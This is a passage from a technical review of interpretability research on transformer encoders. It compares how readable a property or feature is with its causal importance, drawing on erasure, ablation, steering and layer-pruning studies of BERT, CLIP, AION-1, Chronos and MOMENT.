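| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
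| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest counterexample to the argument. A probe could read them easily from the last layer, but erasing them did not harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. However, when the words are hidden, as they mostly are in BERT's training, accuracy starts at 57.7%, and erasing phrase starts or phrase ends lowers it by 0.8 or 1.5 points, a little more than the control does.

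The study's best-known finding is that probe accuracy doesn't predict the effect of erasure. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.09 in magnitude (p = 0.871). This is much weaker evidence than the phrase boundaries provide, because the test could only have detected an almost perfect relationship. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

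The near-zero correlation also depends on how we measure damage and probe accuracy. The six properties rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions erased, so properties with many labels look important partly because erasing them destroys more of the vector. If we subtract the damage caused by the random control, the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to 0.58. If we keep the raw damage but measure each probe by its gain over guessing the most common label, the correlation is 0.77. With six properties, neither correlation is significant, but they don't suggest that damage and probe accuracy are independent. Elazar and colleagues warn that the unequal amounts erased make it hard to say which property matters more.

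### The same test with better erasers

Erasing 738 of a vector's 768 directions leaves very little of it, so BERT's drop to 7% is weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT for the first three properties in the table. With INLP, the random control did more damage than the real erasure for two of the three. For fine parts of speech, for example, BERT's accuracy was 14.6% after the real erasure and 4.9% after the random one.

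They then tried two methods that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, pointing from the average vector of all the other labels to that label's average vector. LEACE also works from the labels and provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. For grammatical relations, each method needed only 41 directions.

| BERT's accuracy after erasing | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
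|---|---|---|---|
| With mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| With LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random directions, as many as either method removes | 93.7–94.0% | 93.9–94.0% | 94.0–94.1% |

BERT does use these three properties, since erasing them now does clearly more harm than the control. But the harm is much smaller than with INLP. For grammatical relations, the loss is between 7 and 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study, so most of the original damage must have come from other information that INLP destroyed.

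Coarse parts of speech are the easiest of the three properties to read and the least damaging to erase. This goes against the idea that readability predicts use, but three overlapping properties can't settle the question. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data for phrase boundaries, so the best counterexample in the original study has not had the same check. Still, INLP removed only 22 to 36 directions in that case, and excessive damage can't explain why the removal had no effect.

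### Where a property is readable and where it matters

The results so far concern the last layer. Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at each layer of BERT in turn and let the later layers run on the result. For coarse parts of speech, probe accuracy did not identify the layers where erasure did the most damage. With the words hidden, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the property accurately only towards the end. With the words visible, probes could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but the damage peaked at layer 11, at 41 points.

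Part of the peak at layer 11 may arise because few layers remain after it to rebuild the erased property. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. After erasure in the second half of the network, they lost 17 to 46 points. Later layers can apparently rebuild the property from traces that a linear eraser misses, and more of these layers remain after an early erasure. These layer-by-layer results also rely on INLP, so its side effects may have influenced them.

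Huang and Chang (2025) found the same kind of mismatch in an image encoder, using a different intervention. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, they fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on an image with two objects and an image with one, and copied the vector at one position from the first run into the second. If the answer changed from 1 to 2, the copied vector had influenced the count.

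In the middle layers, copying the vector of an object present in both images was enough to change the answer, although probes on such positions predicted the count poorly at that depth. By the last layers, these probes predicted it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vectors no longer had any effect. At the special position that represents the whole image, probes predicted the count with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on, but copying that position's vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

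Part of this follows from the architecture. If the prediction head uses only the special position, as in the standard design, then nothing at the other positions can affect the answer after the last layer, even if a probe can decode it. The low readability in the middle layers may also be misleading, because each probe was given one position at a time, while attention can combine weak traces from many. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of artificial images on one model, so the pattern may not hold for photographs. Their results do show, for one property in one encoder, that interventions can have the least effect in the layers where a probe is most accurate.

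### A galaxy model where the best probe found the wrong component

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, examined AION-1, whose encoder has 12 blocks. They trained a small network on the encoder's output to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in true redshifts that the predictions account for. R² was 0.869 when the model received only the galaxy's total brightness in several wavelength bands and a measure of dust in the Milky Way, and 0.931 when it also received an image.

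At the level of whole blocks, readability and causal importance coincided. Adding the image improved a linear probe for redshift by 0.02 before block 1 and by 0.07 after it, and the other eleven blocks together added only 0.02 more. To test causal importance, Zhang and colleagues swapped each galaxy's image for another galaxy's, which lowered R² to −0.13, worse than always predicting the average. Restoring only block 1's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931. Putting block 1's corrupted contribution into an otherwise normal run lowered it to −0.11, and no other block passed both tests.

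The agreement does not hold among the attention heads within block 1. Each block has 12 of these heads, which compute attention in parallel and have their outputs added together. Head 1 was the best head for reading seven of the eight properties tested, including spatial extent (how far a galaxy's light spreads out), but zeroing its output changed R² by less than 0.002 for both compact and extended galaxies. Head 3 was the worst for reading spatial extent and about average for redshift, yet zeroing it lowered R² by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most damaging head in the block. With head 3 intact and the other eleven heads fixed at their average outputs, the model reached an R² of 0.928.

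The model does use spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the galaxy in each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556, far below the score without any image. The model can do without head 1 because the other eleven heads carry the same information. A probe on those eleven together read spatial extent slightly better than a probe on head 1 alone.

Even erasing spatial extent from the whole of block 1's output with LEACE removed it only temporarily. The erasure lowered a linear probe's R² for spatial extent from 0.903 to 0, but one attention step later R² was back at 0.909. The erasure still had a lasting effect, lowering the score of a redshift probe at the end of the encoder by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control erasure with shuffled labels.

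Head 3 has the opposite problem: it is important, but nobody can identify what it does. The galaxy property it encoded best relative to the other heads was dust, but a linear probe for dust reached an R² of only 0.264. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation drawn from astronomy and from the head's attention pattern, and none fit. The head's output didn't seem to contain the missing redshift information directly either, since adding that output to a redshift probe without image data closed only 5% of the gap to the probe with image data. The head still ranked high under a different ablation method, so its rank isn't just an effect of unnatural zeros.

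A search for nameable features would have picked out head 1 and missed head 3. This result covers only heads in one model on one task, and labelled SAE features might behave differently. But it shows that whether richness and importance coincide can depend on the size of the parts being compared, since they coincided for blocks but not for heads.

### Encoders in which nameable parts do change the output

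The strongest evidence on the other side comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog". Since its image encoder has a residual stream, the final image vector is a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step:

image vector = P·start + Σ P·attention_l + Σ P·feedforward_l

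The matrix P converts the encoder's output into the space that images and captions share. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, replaced terms of this sum with their averages over many images. In a large version of the model, replacing every feed-forward term at once lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing all the attention terms except the last four also changed accuracy little, but replacing those four as well reduced it drastically.

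They then looked for words to describe the heads in these last four layers. An algorithm searched a pool of sentences for those whose directions in the shared space accounted for most of the variation in a head's output. Some heads had clear themes, such as colours, shapes, letters or the number of objects. On a set of bird photographs with misleading cues, using the descriptions to find and remove the heads associated with those cues raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%.

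Late attention layers in CLIP therefore contain heads that people can describe and that affect the output. This does not show that the most describable layers are the most important, because Gandelsman and colleagues labelled heads only in the last four layers, which they chose for their direct effect on the output. Earlier layers might be just as describable. The method is also poorly suited to them, because it compares each head's output with text in the final shared space, and an early head may write information in a form that only later layers can use.

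The experiment also measured only direct effects, so an early layer could still influence the image vector through the layers after it. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), measured one kind of indirect effect: what feed-forward neurons contribute to the output through later attention heads, with the attention weights held fixed. In a 12-layer version of CLIP, these contributions mattered most in layers 8 to 10, so the feed-forward parts that looked almost irrelevant in the first study do affect the output.

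The follow-up also shows how much a network can compensate. Averaging the contributions of all layer 9 neurons along this route left CLIP with 29.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 52.3% when the neurons themselves were averaged and the rest of the network could respond. The first figure reflects how much the neurons contribute in normal operation, and the second reflects how much the model depends on them.

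Individual neurons could also be described in words, although a single neuron often responded to unrelated things such as ships and cars. These descriptions were tested on layer 9, so it is again unclear whether neurons in earlier layers are harder to describe.

Labelling CLIP features by their most active image patch also leads to more mistakes in late layers. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained autoencoders at every layer of a large CLIP encoder and traced which parts of an image made each feature fire. One feature that they named "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face triggered it. Such displaced features were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% of those inspected at layer 22. Han and colleagues did not study how the features affect the model's output.

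Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested the effect on the output by editing a classifier's weights. An autoencoder first finds features in the vector just before the classifier. To suppress a feature, the method then shrinks each classifier weight according to how strongly the feature's direction uses that coordinate:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here c_j is the feature's value at coordinate j, and α sets the strength of the edit. The autoencoder is used only to find the direction, so its reconstruction error never enters the network. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes almost unchanged. Flovik gives the detailed results for ResNet-18, which isn't a transformer, and reports similarly precise control for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

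The experiment shows that some nameable features are causally important, but it was set up to find them. Flovik selected features that were strongly active for one class, at the last point before the classifier. A feature that stands for "church" at that point would almost certainly affect the score for churches. The autoencoder covers only this point, so the study does not compare layers.

Even so, one of its features had a clear label that was a poor guide to how the model used it. A "tower" feature in ResNet-18 responded to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, probably because the model can also recognise a church by its steeple or stained glass.

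For time series, *TimeSAE* reports that strengthening particular features of MOMENT-1-large shifts its forecasts in a predictable, linear way. In earlier work on concept steering, Wiliński and colleagues also shifted forecasts by adding directions to a model's internal vectors. These experiments show that changing a feature can change a forecast, but not that the model depends on that feature. A linear response is weak evidence of such dependence, because a small change in almost any direction shifts a smooth function's output roughly linearly. Random directions of the same length would be the natural control. The abstract of *TimeSAE* mentions no comparison between layers.

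All four studies support the claim that people can find and name parts of an encoder that affect its output. None of them measures both semantic richness and causal importance at every layer, so they don't support the stronger claim that the richest layers are the most important.

### Features that describe the input and features that change the output

A feature can be meaningful in two ways. People can often say which inputs make it fire, and sometimes how strengthening it changes the output. In 2025, Arad and colleagues divided features into input features, which describe what the model has received, and output features, which change what it produces. Mishra's labels for Chronos-T5 describe inputs. A feature labeled "level shift" fires when the history contains a jump, but the label doesn't show whether strengthening the feature would make the forecast jump.

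*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE features in two ways, by how closely they match a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Many of the features that the probe relied on reflected a property without driving the model's behaviour. Others ranked highly on both measures and did influence behaviour, so a label based on inputs has some value as a guide but needs a causal test to back it up.

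The most detailed tests of single features come from decoder-only language models, so they bear on encoders only indirectly. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Ablating a feature that responded strongly to one name reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7 in the intact model. But when Munigety ablated fifteen such features together, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. More selective features tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56.

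This is a small study of one narrow task, and the 98% may considerably understate the damage, since accuracy doesn't change until the preference reverses. Still, the negative correlation is consistent with the 40-feature test by Sarkar and Deka, where features with larger causal scores were rated slightly less coherent. Neither result is strong enough to show that clear features are weaker in general.

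A much larger study better supports the view that models use nameable features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six decoder-only models. They concentrated on features that fire on a single word and its close variants, whose labels are in little doubt. Deleting such features significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding word in 178 of 208 layer conditions, each of which was one layer of a particular model with a particular autoencoder.

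A significant effect can still be small. Features for content nouns made up about half of those tested, and deleting one lowered the word's score by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6%. Features for numbers were much rarer, but deleting one lowered the score by 0.522 on average, which reduces the odds by about 41%. The largest group of nameable features was therefore far from the most important per feature, which a count of labels would not show.

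Cho and colleagues' choice of features to ablate also makes an effect more likely. They chose directions that closely match a word's vector in the model's vocabulary. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same vectors to score words at the output, so removing one of these directions near the end of the model almost necessarily lowers that word's score. A feature for seasonality in a forecasting encoder has no such built-in link to the output.

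Deleting a feature in an early layer caused damage by disrupting the layers after it, whereas deleting one in a late layer changed the output directly. The late-layer results are so a poor guide to block 23 of Chronos-T5-Large, which affects the forecast only through the decoder.

Information may also be readable at too many layers for a probe to single one out. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines Chameleon-7B, a language model that also handles images. A full probe succeeded at every layer, and a narrower probe that read only one direction succeeded at layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe was perfectly accurate there, but the probe results alone would not have distinguished layer 5 from its neighbours.

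Cho and colleagues' results also varied with the family of autoencoders (a set trained with the same method). With the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families, the model didn't readily recover when a feature was deleted. With LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its previous rank 96% to 98% of the time, as if other features could replace the missing one. Changing only the autoencoder's activation function, the rule that decides which features are active, reversed the direction of the difference instead of removing it. Cho and colleagues conclude that something else in the training method is responsible.

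This matters for any comparison between layers that uses one autoencoder per layer, as Mishra's does. If a different autoencoder recipe can make a necessary feature replaceable, block 23 could lack features that cause damage when ablated partly because of how its autoencoder divided up the layer. Repeating the ablations with autoencoders from two or three families would show whether block 11 still has the most damaging features.

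## Which layers can be removed without loss

Removing a whole layer requires no autoencoder, so the result doesn't depend on how someone divided the layer into features. The experimenter passes the residual stream past the layer unchanged, which removes only that layer's contribution, and then measures the prediction. Most researchers who have tried this wanted smaller, faster models, and some found that a transformer could lose half its layers and still work well. How well the model still works depends on the task, which layers they remove, how many they remove together, and whether they train the shortened model afterwards.

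### Text encoders

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, removed two, four or six of the 12 layers of BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant trained on more text) and XLNet (an autoregressive model of similar size). They compared removing the top layers, the bottom layers, the middle layers, alternate layers, and the layers that changed their input least. They then trained each shortened model on seven language tasks.

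When removing four or six layers, removing them from the top worked best. Removing layers from the bottom was worst in every model. The table shows how many points each model lost without its top six layers. A negative number means the score improved.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2.18 | 0.23 | 1.72 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 2.91 | 2.00 | 2.49 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 3.49 | 1.73 | 2.32 |
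| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.72 | −0.43 | −0.07 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 2.89 | 4.33 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 7.84 | 2.70 | 5.64 |
| Average | 2.91 | 1.64 | 1.81 |

The paper gives RoBERTa's average loss as only 0.89, but that figure matches the average over the first five tasks, whereas the other two models' averages cover all seven. The last two tasks are also noisy. BERT lost 5.05 points on RTE without its top two layers, but that is only 14 of 277 questions, and Sajjad and colleagues found the difference wasn't statistically significant.

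Some tasks need far less depth than others. With only its first three layers, XLNet stayed within one point of its full score on detecting duplicate questions. BERT could lose just one layer before its score on QNLI fell by more than a point.

These results don't show how much a trained encoder relies on its top layers, because the remaining layers could adapt. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, came closer to an ablation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers all share the same weights, on each of 12 tasks. Representations were similar among the early layers and among the late layers, but differed between the two groups. Discarding the top few layers did not hurt performance, even without further training.

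A layer's position was a better guide to whether it could be removed than how little it changed its input. Sajjad and colleagues tried removing the layers whose input and output were most similar. This worked poorly in BERT, where it removed layers 3 and 5, then 8 and 9 as well, but it worked well in XLNet, where it removed layers between 8 and 11. The BERT result fits Hinostroza and colleagues' argument that a small change to the stream can matter a great deal later.

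The middle of BERT is fairly expendable too. Removing layers 6 and 7 lowered its scores by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.33 for removing the top two, although the same cut did serious damage to XLNet. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) studied frozen pretrained models, including BERT-Large, and found that the middle layers are similar to one another but differ from the lower and final ones. On some kinds of problem, skipping layers, reordering them or running them in parallel did limited damage. Layers that can swap places cannot depend closely on each other's exact output.

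Encoders that feed a decoder may have fewer parts that can be removed without loss. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, studied translation models with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. They replaced the output of each attention or feed-forward part with zeros and measured the drop in translation quality. In the encoder, the lower parts were more important. They then removed parts one after another without retraining. Removing three or four did not reduce translation quality, but removing more reduced it significantly.

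The seven parts identified as least important were all in the decoder. The decoder has 18 of the model's 30 parts, so if importance didn't depend on location, the chance of all seven being there would be less than 2%. At least for translation, the decoder seems to have more parts it can do without than the encoder does.

Single blocks are often expendable in image encoders as well. Kousar and Zia (2026) found that ablating the attention part of one block lowered performance by about two percentage points in two attention-only models, and that ablating a whole block of MambaVision lowered it by less than half a point. But in the astronomy model AION-1, corrupting only what block 1 added was enough to ruin the redshift predictions.

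Which layers can be removed without loss can depend on the task, at least in decoder-only models. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) removed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn. Removing one of a few critical layers, such as layer 23 of Qwen, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80%. On trivia questions, the most damaging single removal reduced accuracy by 10% to 30%, so a test on trivia alone would have missed the layers that matter most for mathematics.

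### Groups of similar layers in Chronos and MOMENT

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed layers from the encoder of Chronos-T5-Large, the model that Mishra studied, and from MOMENT-Large. Both encoders have 24 layers. To decide which layers to remove, they measured how similar the layers were with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Phang and colleagues had used:

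CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain two layers' vectors for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The pruning procedure has three steps:

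1. Calculate CKA for every pair of layers.
2. Find groups of neighbouring layers that are all similar to one another (the paper calls them blocks).
3. Keep the first and last layer of each group and skip those in between.

Wiliński and colleagues found the groups by eye. They also propose an automatic method that adds the next layer to a group only if its CKA with every layer already in the group exceeds a threshold. The method discards groups that are too small.



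The idea has some support from decoder-only models. In OPT-1.3B, *CRaSh* (2023) found that removing layers from within a cluster of similar ones preserved the model's predictions better than removing layers at even intervals.

For Chronos, the table shows the change in forecast error without further training. The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast that repeats earlier values. The last column is the geometric mean of the changes on the paper's 27 datasets, calculated from its published scores.

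| Group | Layers skipped | Hourly ETT data | 15-minute ETT data | Average over 27 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2 and 3 | +9.3% | +14.5% | +3% |
| 5–9 | 6 to 8 | −1.4% | +20.7% | −1% |
| 10–13 | 11 and 12 | +0.3% | +0.7% | +1% |
| 15–22 | 16 to 21 | +15.9% | +1.1% | +7% |
| All four | 13 layers | +40.9% | +36.6% | +17% |

Layers 11 and 12 are the easiest to remove on the ETT data. Skipping layers 6 to 8 looks even better on average, since it lowered the error on 18 of the 27 datasets, but it raised the error by a fifth on the 15-minute ETT data. An average change in error near zero can therefore hide a large increase on a particular kind of series.

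Removing all four groups together raised the error by 17%. Compounding the average changes from removing each group separately would give a rise of only about 10%. On one electricity dataset, the error doubled when all four groups were removed.

MOMENT's groups were layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23. Wiliński and colleagues tested the model on imputation, which means filling in hidden stretches of a series. When they skipped layers 20–22, the mean absolute error to three decimal places fell on three of nine datasets, stayed the same on two and rose on four, although they describe the result as an improvement on five. Skipping the inner layers of all three groups, 14 in total, raised the error on every dataset, by 19% to 95%.

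The version without those 14 layers did much better after fine-tuning for forecasting, with squared error within about 3% of the full model's on five datasets and 9% lower on the sixth. Because the task also changed, fine-tuning may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the claim that pruning preserves accuracy holds much better for MOMENT when the remaining layers are fine-tuned.

A layer can have high CKA with its neighbour and still be necessary. CKA ignores rotation, so a layer that applied the same rotation to every vector would appear identical to the one before it, even though later layers might depend on that rotation. Neighbouring layers also share almost everything in the residual stream, so high similarity is likely from the start. The pruning results are therefore much better evidence of a layer's importance than the similarity scores.

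### Locating and steering concepts

The same study located concepts in the layers of MOMENT. Wiliński and colleagues generated flat series, rising and falling trends, and regular waves. At each layer and position, they trained a linear probe to tell two kinds of series apart and measured how far apart the model placed them:

separation = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the two kinds of series, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 2, the separation is 16/4 = 4.

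Some concepts became separable only at particular layers. The first and last patches of a series were enough to distinguish rising trends from falling ones, but distinguishing a flat series from a wave required the whole series. No location stood out for a wave's amplitude, possibly because MOMENT rescales every input before processing it. The separation scores run from 0 to 1 within each comparison, so they show where a concept is clearest but not whether one concept is clearer than another. The study doesn't test whether layers where concepts become separable are harder to remove.

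To test whether these concepts could change the output, Wiliński and colleagues steered the models. For each layer l, they took the median vectors for waves and subtracted the median vectors for flat series. They then added the difference, S_l, while the model processed a new series:

h_l ← h_l + λS_l

λ sets the strength of the push. A value of 1 worked for MOMENT, while Chronos needed about 0.1. The push added a wave, a trend or both to a flat series in MOMENT's reconstructions and in Chronos's forecasts, but steering a single position was not enough.

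The method steers all layers at once, so it can't show which layer matters most. A layer that pruning would remove might still respond well to steering because its state contains everything that earlier layers added.

They also tried the method on real heartbeats, with a classifier working from MOMENT's output. It had correctly labelled 30 heartbeats as normal, and after steering it labelled all 30 as abnormal. This is a less demanding test than changing a forecast, because we would expect the labels to change if the classifier uses the vectors that steering has just pushed towards the abnormal ones.

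### Redundancy in five forecasting models

Bao and colleagues set the output of a layer's attention heads, its feed-forward part or both to zero in five forecasting models: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt (a faster version that forecasts several steps at once), TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai. When they removed both, losing the middle layers did the least damage in all five models, and the first and last layers mattered most.

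To compare layers, they calculated 1 minus the rank correlation between the original and altered forecasts. This shows whether a forecast still rises and falls at the same times, but not whether its level has changed. A model that used to predict 10, 12 and 11 and now predicts 110, 112 and 111 would appear unharmed. They therefore also measured MASE on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length.

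The largest removals targeted the heads that seemed least useful. Bao and colleagues ranked the heads within a layer by stable rank, which they calculated from the matrix that a head uses to match queries with keys:

stable rank = sum of squared singular values / largest squared singular value

A singular value measures how strongly the matrix acts along one direction. A matrix with three equal singular values has a stable rank of 3, while one with values of 4, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 18/16, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates. The idea is that heads with a low stable rank compare positions on a few specific properties and are more likely to attend sharply to particular moments in the past. In several of the most expendable layers, removing the heads with a high stable rank first worked better, though this wasn't true at every depth.

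For each layer, they looked for the smallest number of heads that kept the error within 1% of the original. They then combined the cuts from several layers:

| Model | Heads removed | Feed-forward parts removed | Change in MASE | Change in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | +4.24% | +0.19% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | +10.71% | +6.42% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | +6.12% | +5.86% |
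| Toto | 29% | 0 | +3.54% | +3.60% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 | +8.54% | +8.73% |

In the first row, the central forecast got slightly worse, while the predicted distribution as a whole scored almost the same. But even this cut raised MASE by 5% or more in at least 38 of the 97 combinations.

The losses might also be larger on new data, since Bao and colleagues report them on a benchmark they had used to help choose the cuts. Chronos-Bolt had an additional advantage because the only version they could find had been trained on GIFT-Eval data.

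The choice of heads mattered a great deal. Removing the same number at random from TimesFM completely destroyed the structure of some example forecasts. In Chronos, removing a single sharply focused head from layer 4 did the same to some examples, although the paper includes layer 4 in the range it describes as redundant. A layer can therefore seem expendable on average but still contain a head that particular forecasts depend on.

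When only attention heads are removed, Toto is an exception to the pattern of expendable middle layers. Its most expendable layers were 2, 9, 10 and 11, the last layer (counting from zero). Bao and colleagues note that some models have important feed-forward parts in their late layers, which may explain why removing a whole late layer does more harm than removing only its attention.

As further evidence that the middle layers of Chronos are redundant, they applied the model's output step after each decoder layer, as if the model ended there, and found that the middle layers did not improve the forecast. This evidence is weak, because a layer may produce something that the output step can't use until a later layer has processed it.

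The second reason is that the heads within each middle layer had a higher "entropic rank". But by the paper's definition, a high entropic rank means that the heads write in many different directions. If anything, this suggests that they don't duplicate one another, although their combined effect could still be small.



### The critical middle layer of Chronos-T5

These results seem to conflict with Mishra's. Bao and colleagues found that middle layers of Chronos were the easiest to remove, but Mishra found that removing one feature after block 11 of the Chronos-T5-Large encoder raised the CRPS by up to 38.61, the largest effect in that study.

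They almost certainly removed layers only from the decoder, although they never state this outright. They trace the residual stream through the Chronos decoder, and their ablations include cross-attention for models that have it, which is found only in the decoder. They also count 144 heads in Chronos-T5-Base, which is 12 layers of 12 cross-attention heads and leaves out the encoder.

If so, the Chronos-Bolt figures probably describe the decoder as well, and the model still had a complete encoder when it lost six feed-forward parts. TimesFM and Toto are decoder-only. Moirai is the only encoder-only model of the five, and the paper reports its results as plots. When Bao and colleagues removed only Moirai's heads, layer 5 was the most expendable of the 12 layers and the last was among the most important. They caution that a few datasets dominate Moirai's overall score.

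The pruning study by Wiliński and colleagues allows a much closer comparison because it used the same encoder and ETT collection as Mishra. Skipping layers 11 and 12 raised the MASE by less than 1% on both versions of the data. Mishra counts blocks from zero, so Mishra's block 11 is the twelfth layer, which was skipped whether Wiliński and colleagues counted from zero or from one.

They also report the weighted quantile loss, a probabilistic score that approximates a rescaled CRPS. Skipping the two layers raised it from 0.076 to 0.079 on the hourly data and lowered it from 0.068 to 0.063 on the 15-minute data. So the choice between a point-forecast error and a probabilistic one doesn't explain the conflict.

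Mishra deleted features from the state after block 11, which includes everything the first 12 layers added, while Wiliński and colleagues removed only what two layers added. Suppose earlier layers give a feature an activation of 8 and block 11 raises it to 8.2. Skipping block 11 leaves the activation at 8, but deleting the feature from the state after block 11 reduces it to 0. Both results can therefore be correct, and together they suggest that the critical features at block 11 largely come from earlier layers.

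Nobody has tested that directly. An experimenter could skip block 11 and check whether the feature whose deletion caused the most damage is still active in the next layer's input. If it is, block 11 was mostly passing it on. If it has disappeared but the forecast is still good, the damage in Mishra's experiment probably came from the deletion itself, perhaps because it created a state that later layers had never received as input.

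The comparison also shows that we can't judge whether a layer is removable by counting its named features. Mishra labelled about a quarter of the dictionary at block 11 and found the most damaging features there, but the model depends very little on what block 11 adds. We can't make the same comparison for block 23, the last encoder layer, where Mishra found the most named features, because Wiliński and colleagues didn't include it in any group they pruned.

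### Why removing a layer can be harmless

The simplest explanation is that the layer does very little. If it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and later layers don't amplify what it adds, the network behaves much the same without it. Several such layers should also be removable together.

Alternatively, the layer may do something useful that another layer does as well. Suppose two layers supply the values a and b, and a later layer, the reader, computes

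output = min(1, a + b)

If a and b are both 1, their sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either one reduces the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces the output to 0. Each layer therefore looks useless when removed on its own. Wang and Tu warn that two parts may each be redundant even though the model needs at least one of them.

Joint removal can help distinguish these two explanations. In Chronos-T5-Large, removing all four groups of layers together did more harm than their separate effects would suggest, as expected if some groups partly duplicated one another. But the same result could occur if each removal moved the stream further from what the later layers had learned to handle, because small disturbances that are tolerable separately might be severe when combined.

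A third possibility is that later layers compensate, which researchers call self-repair. As Bao and colleagues summarise it, McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when a language model loses attention heads in one layer, heads in other layers increase their effect. Self-repair differs from the earlier example, where both copies were present from the start, because the replacement appears only after something is removed.

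Suppose one layer contributes 1 to a total, and a later layer makes up any shortfall, up to a limit of 0.8. Normally the later layer adds nothing. If the first layer is removed, the later one adds 0.8, so the total falls by only 0.2. If the experimenter also holds the later layer at its normal contribution of zero, the total falls by 1. The difference between the two results, 0.8, is the amount the later layer repairs. Gandelsman and colleagues found a difference of this kind in CLIP. After some neurons were removed, the model did much better when the rest of the network could respond to the loss than when it could not.

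Training can also make a network tolerate missing parts. Dropout, a common training method, randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Wang and Tu trained translation models with four levels of dropout and found that less dropout generally meant fewer unimportant parts. The model without dropout also scored lower on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, than the one with their standard setting (25.58 against 27.56). Some redundancy may therefore be a side effect of training that improves the model.

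More parts became important as Wang and Tu increased the training data for English-French translation from 5 million to 20 million sentence pairs. A layer that is expendable in a model trained on little data might therefore be necessary in the same design trained on more. They could identify most of the important parts after three or four passes through the data but not before training began, so the unimportant parts were not fixed from the start.

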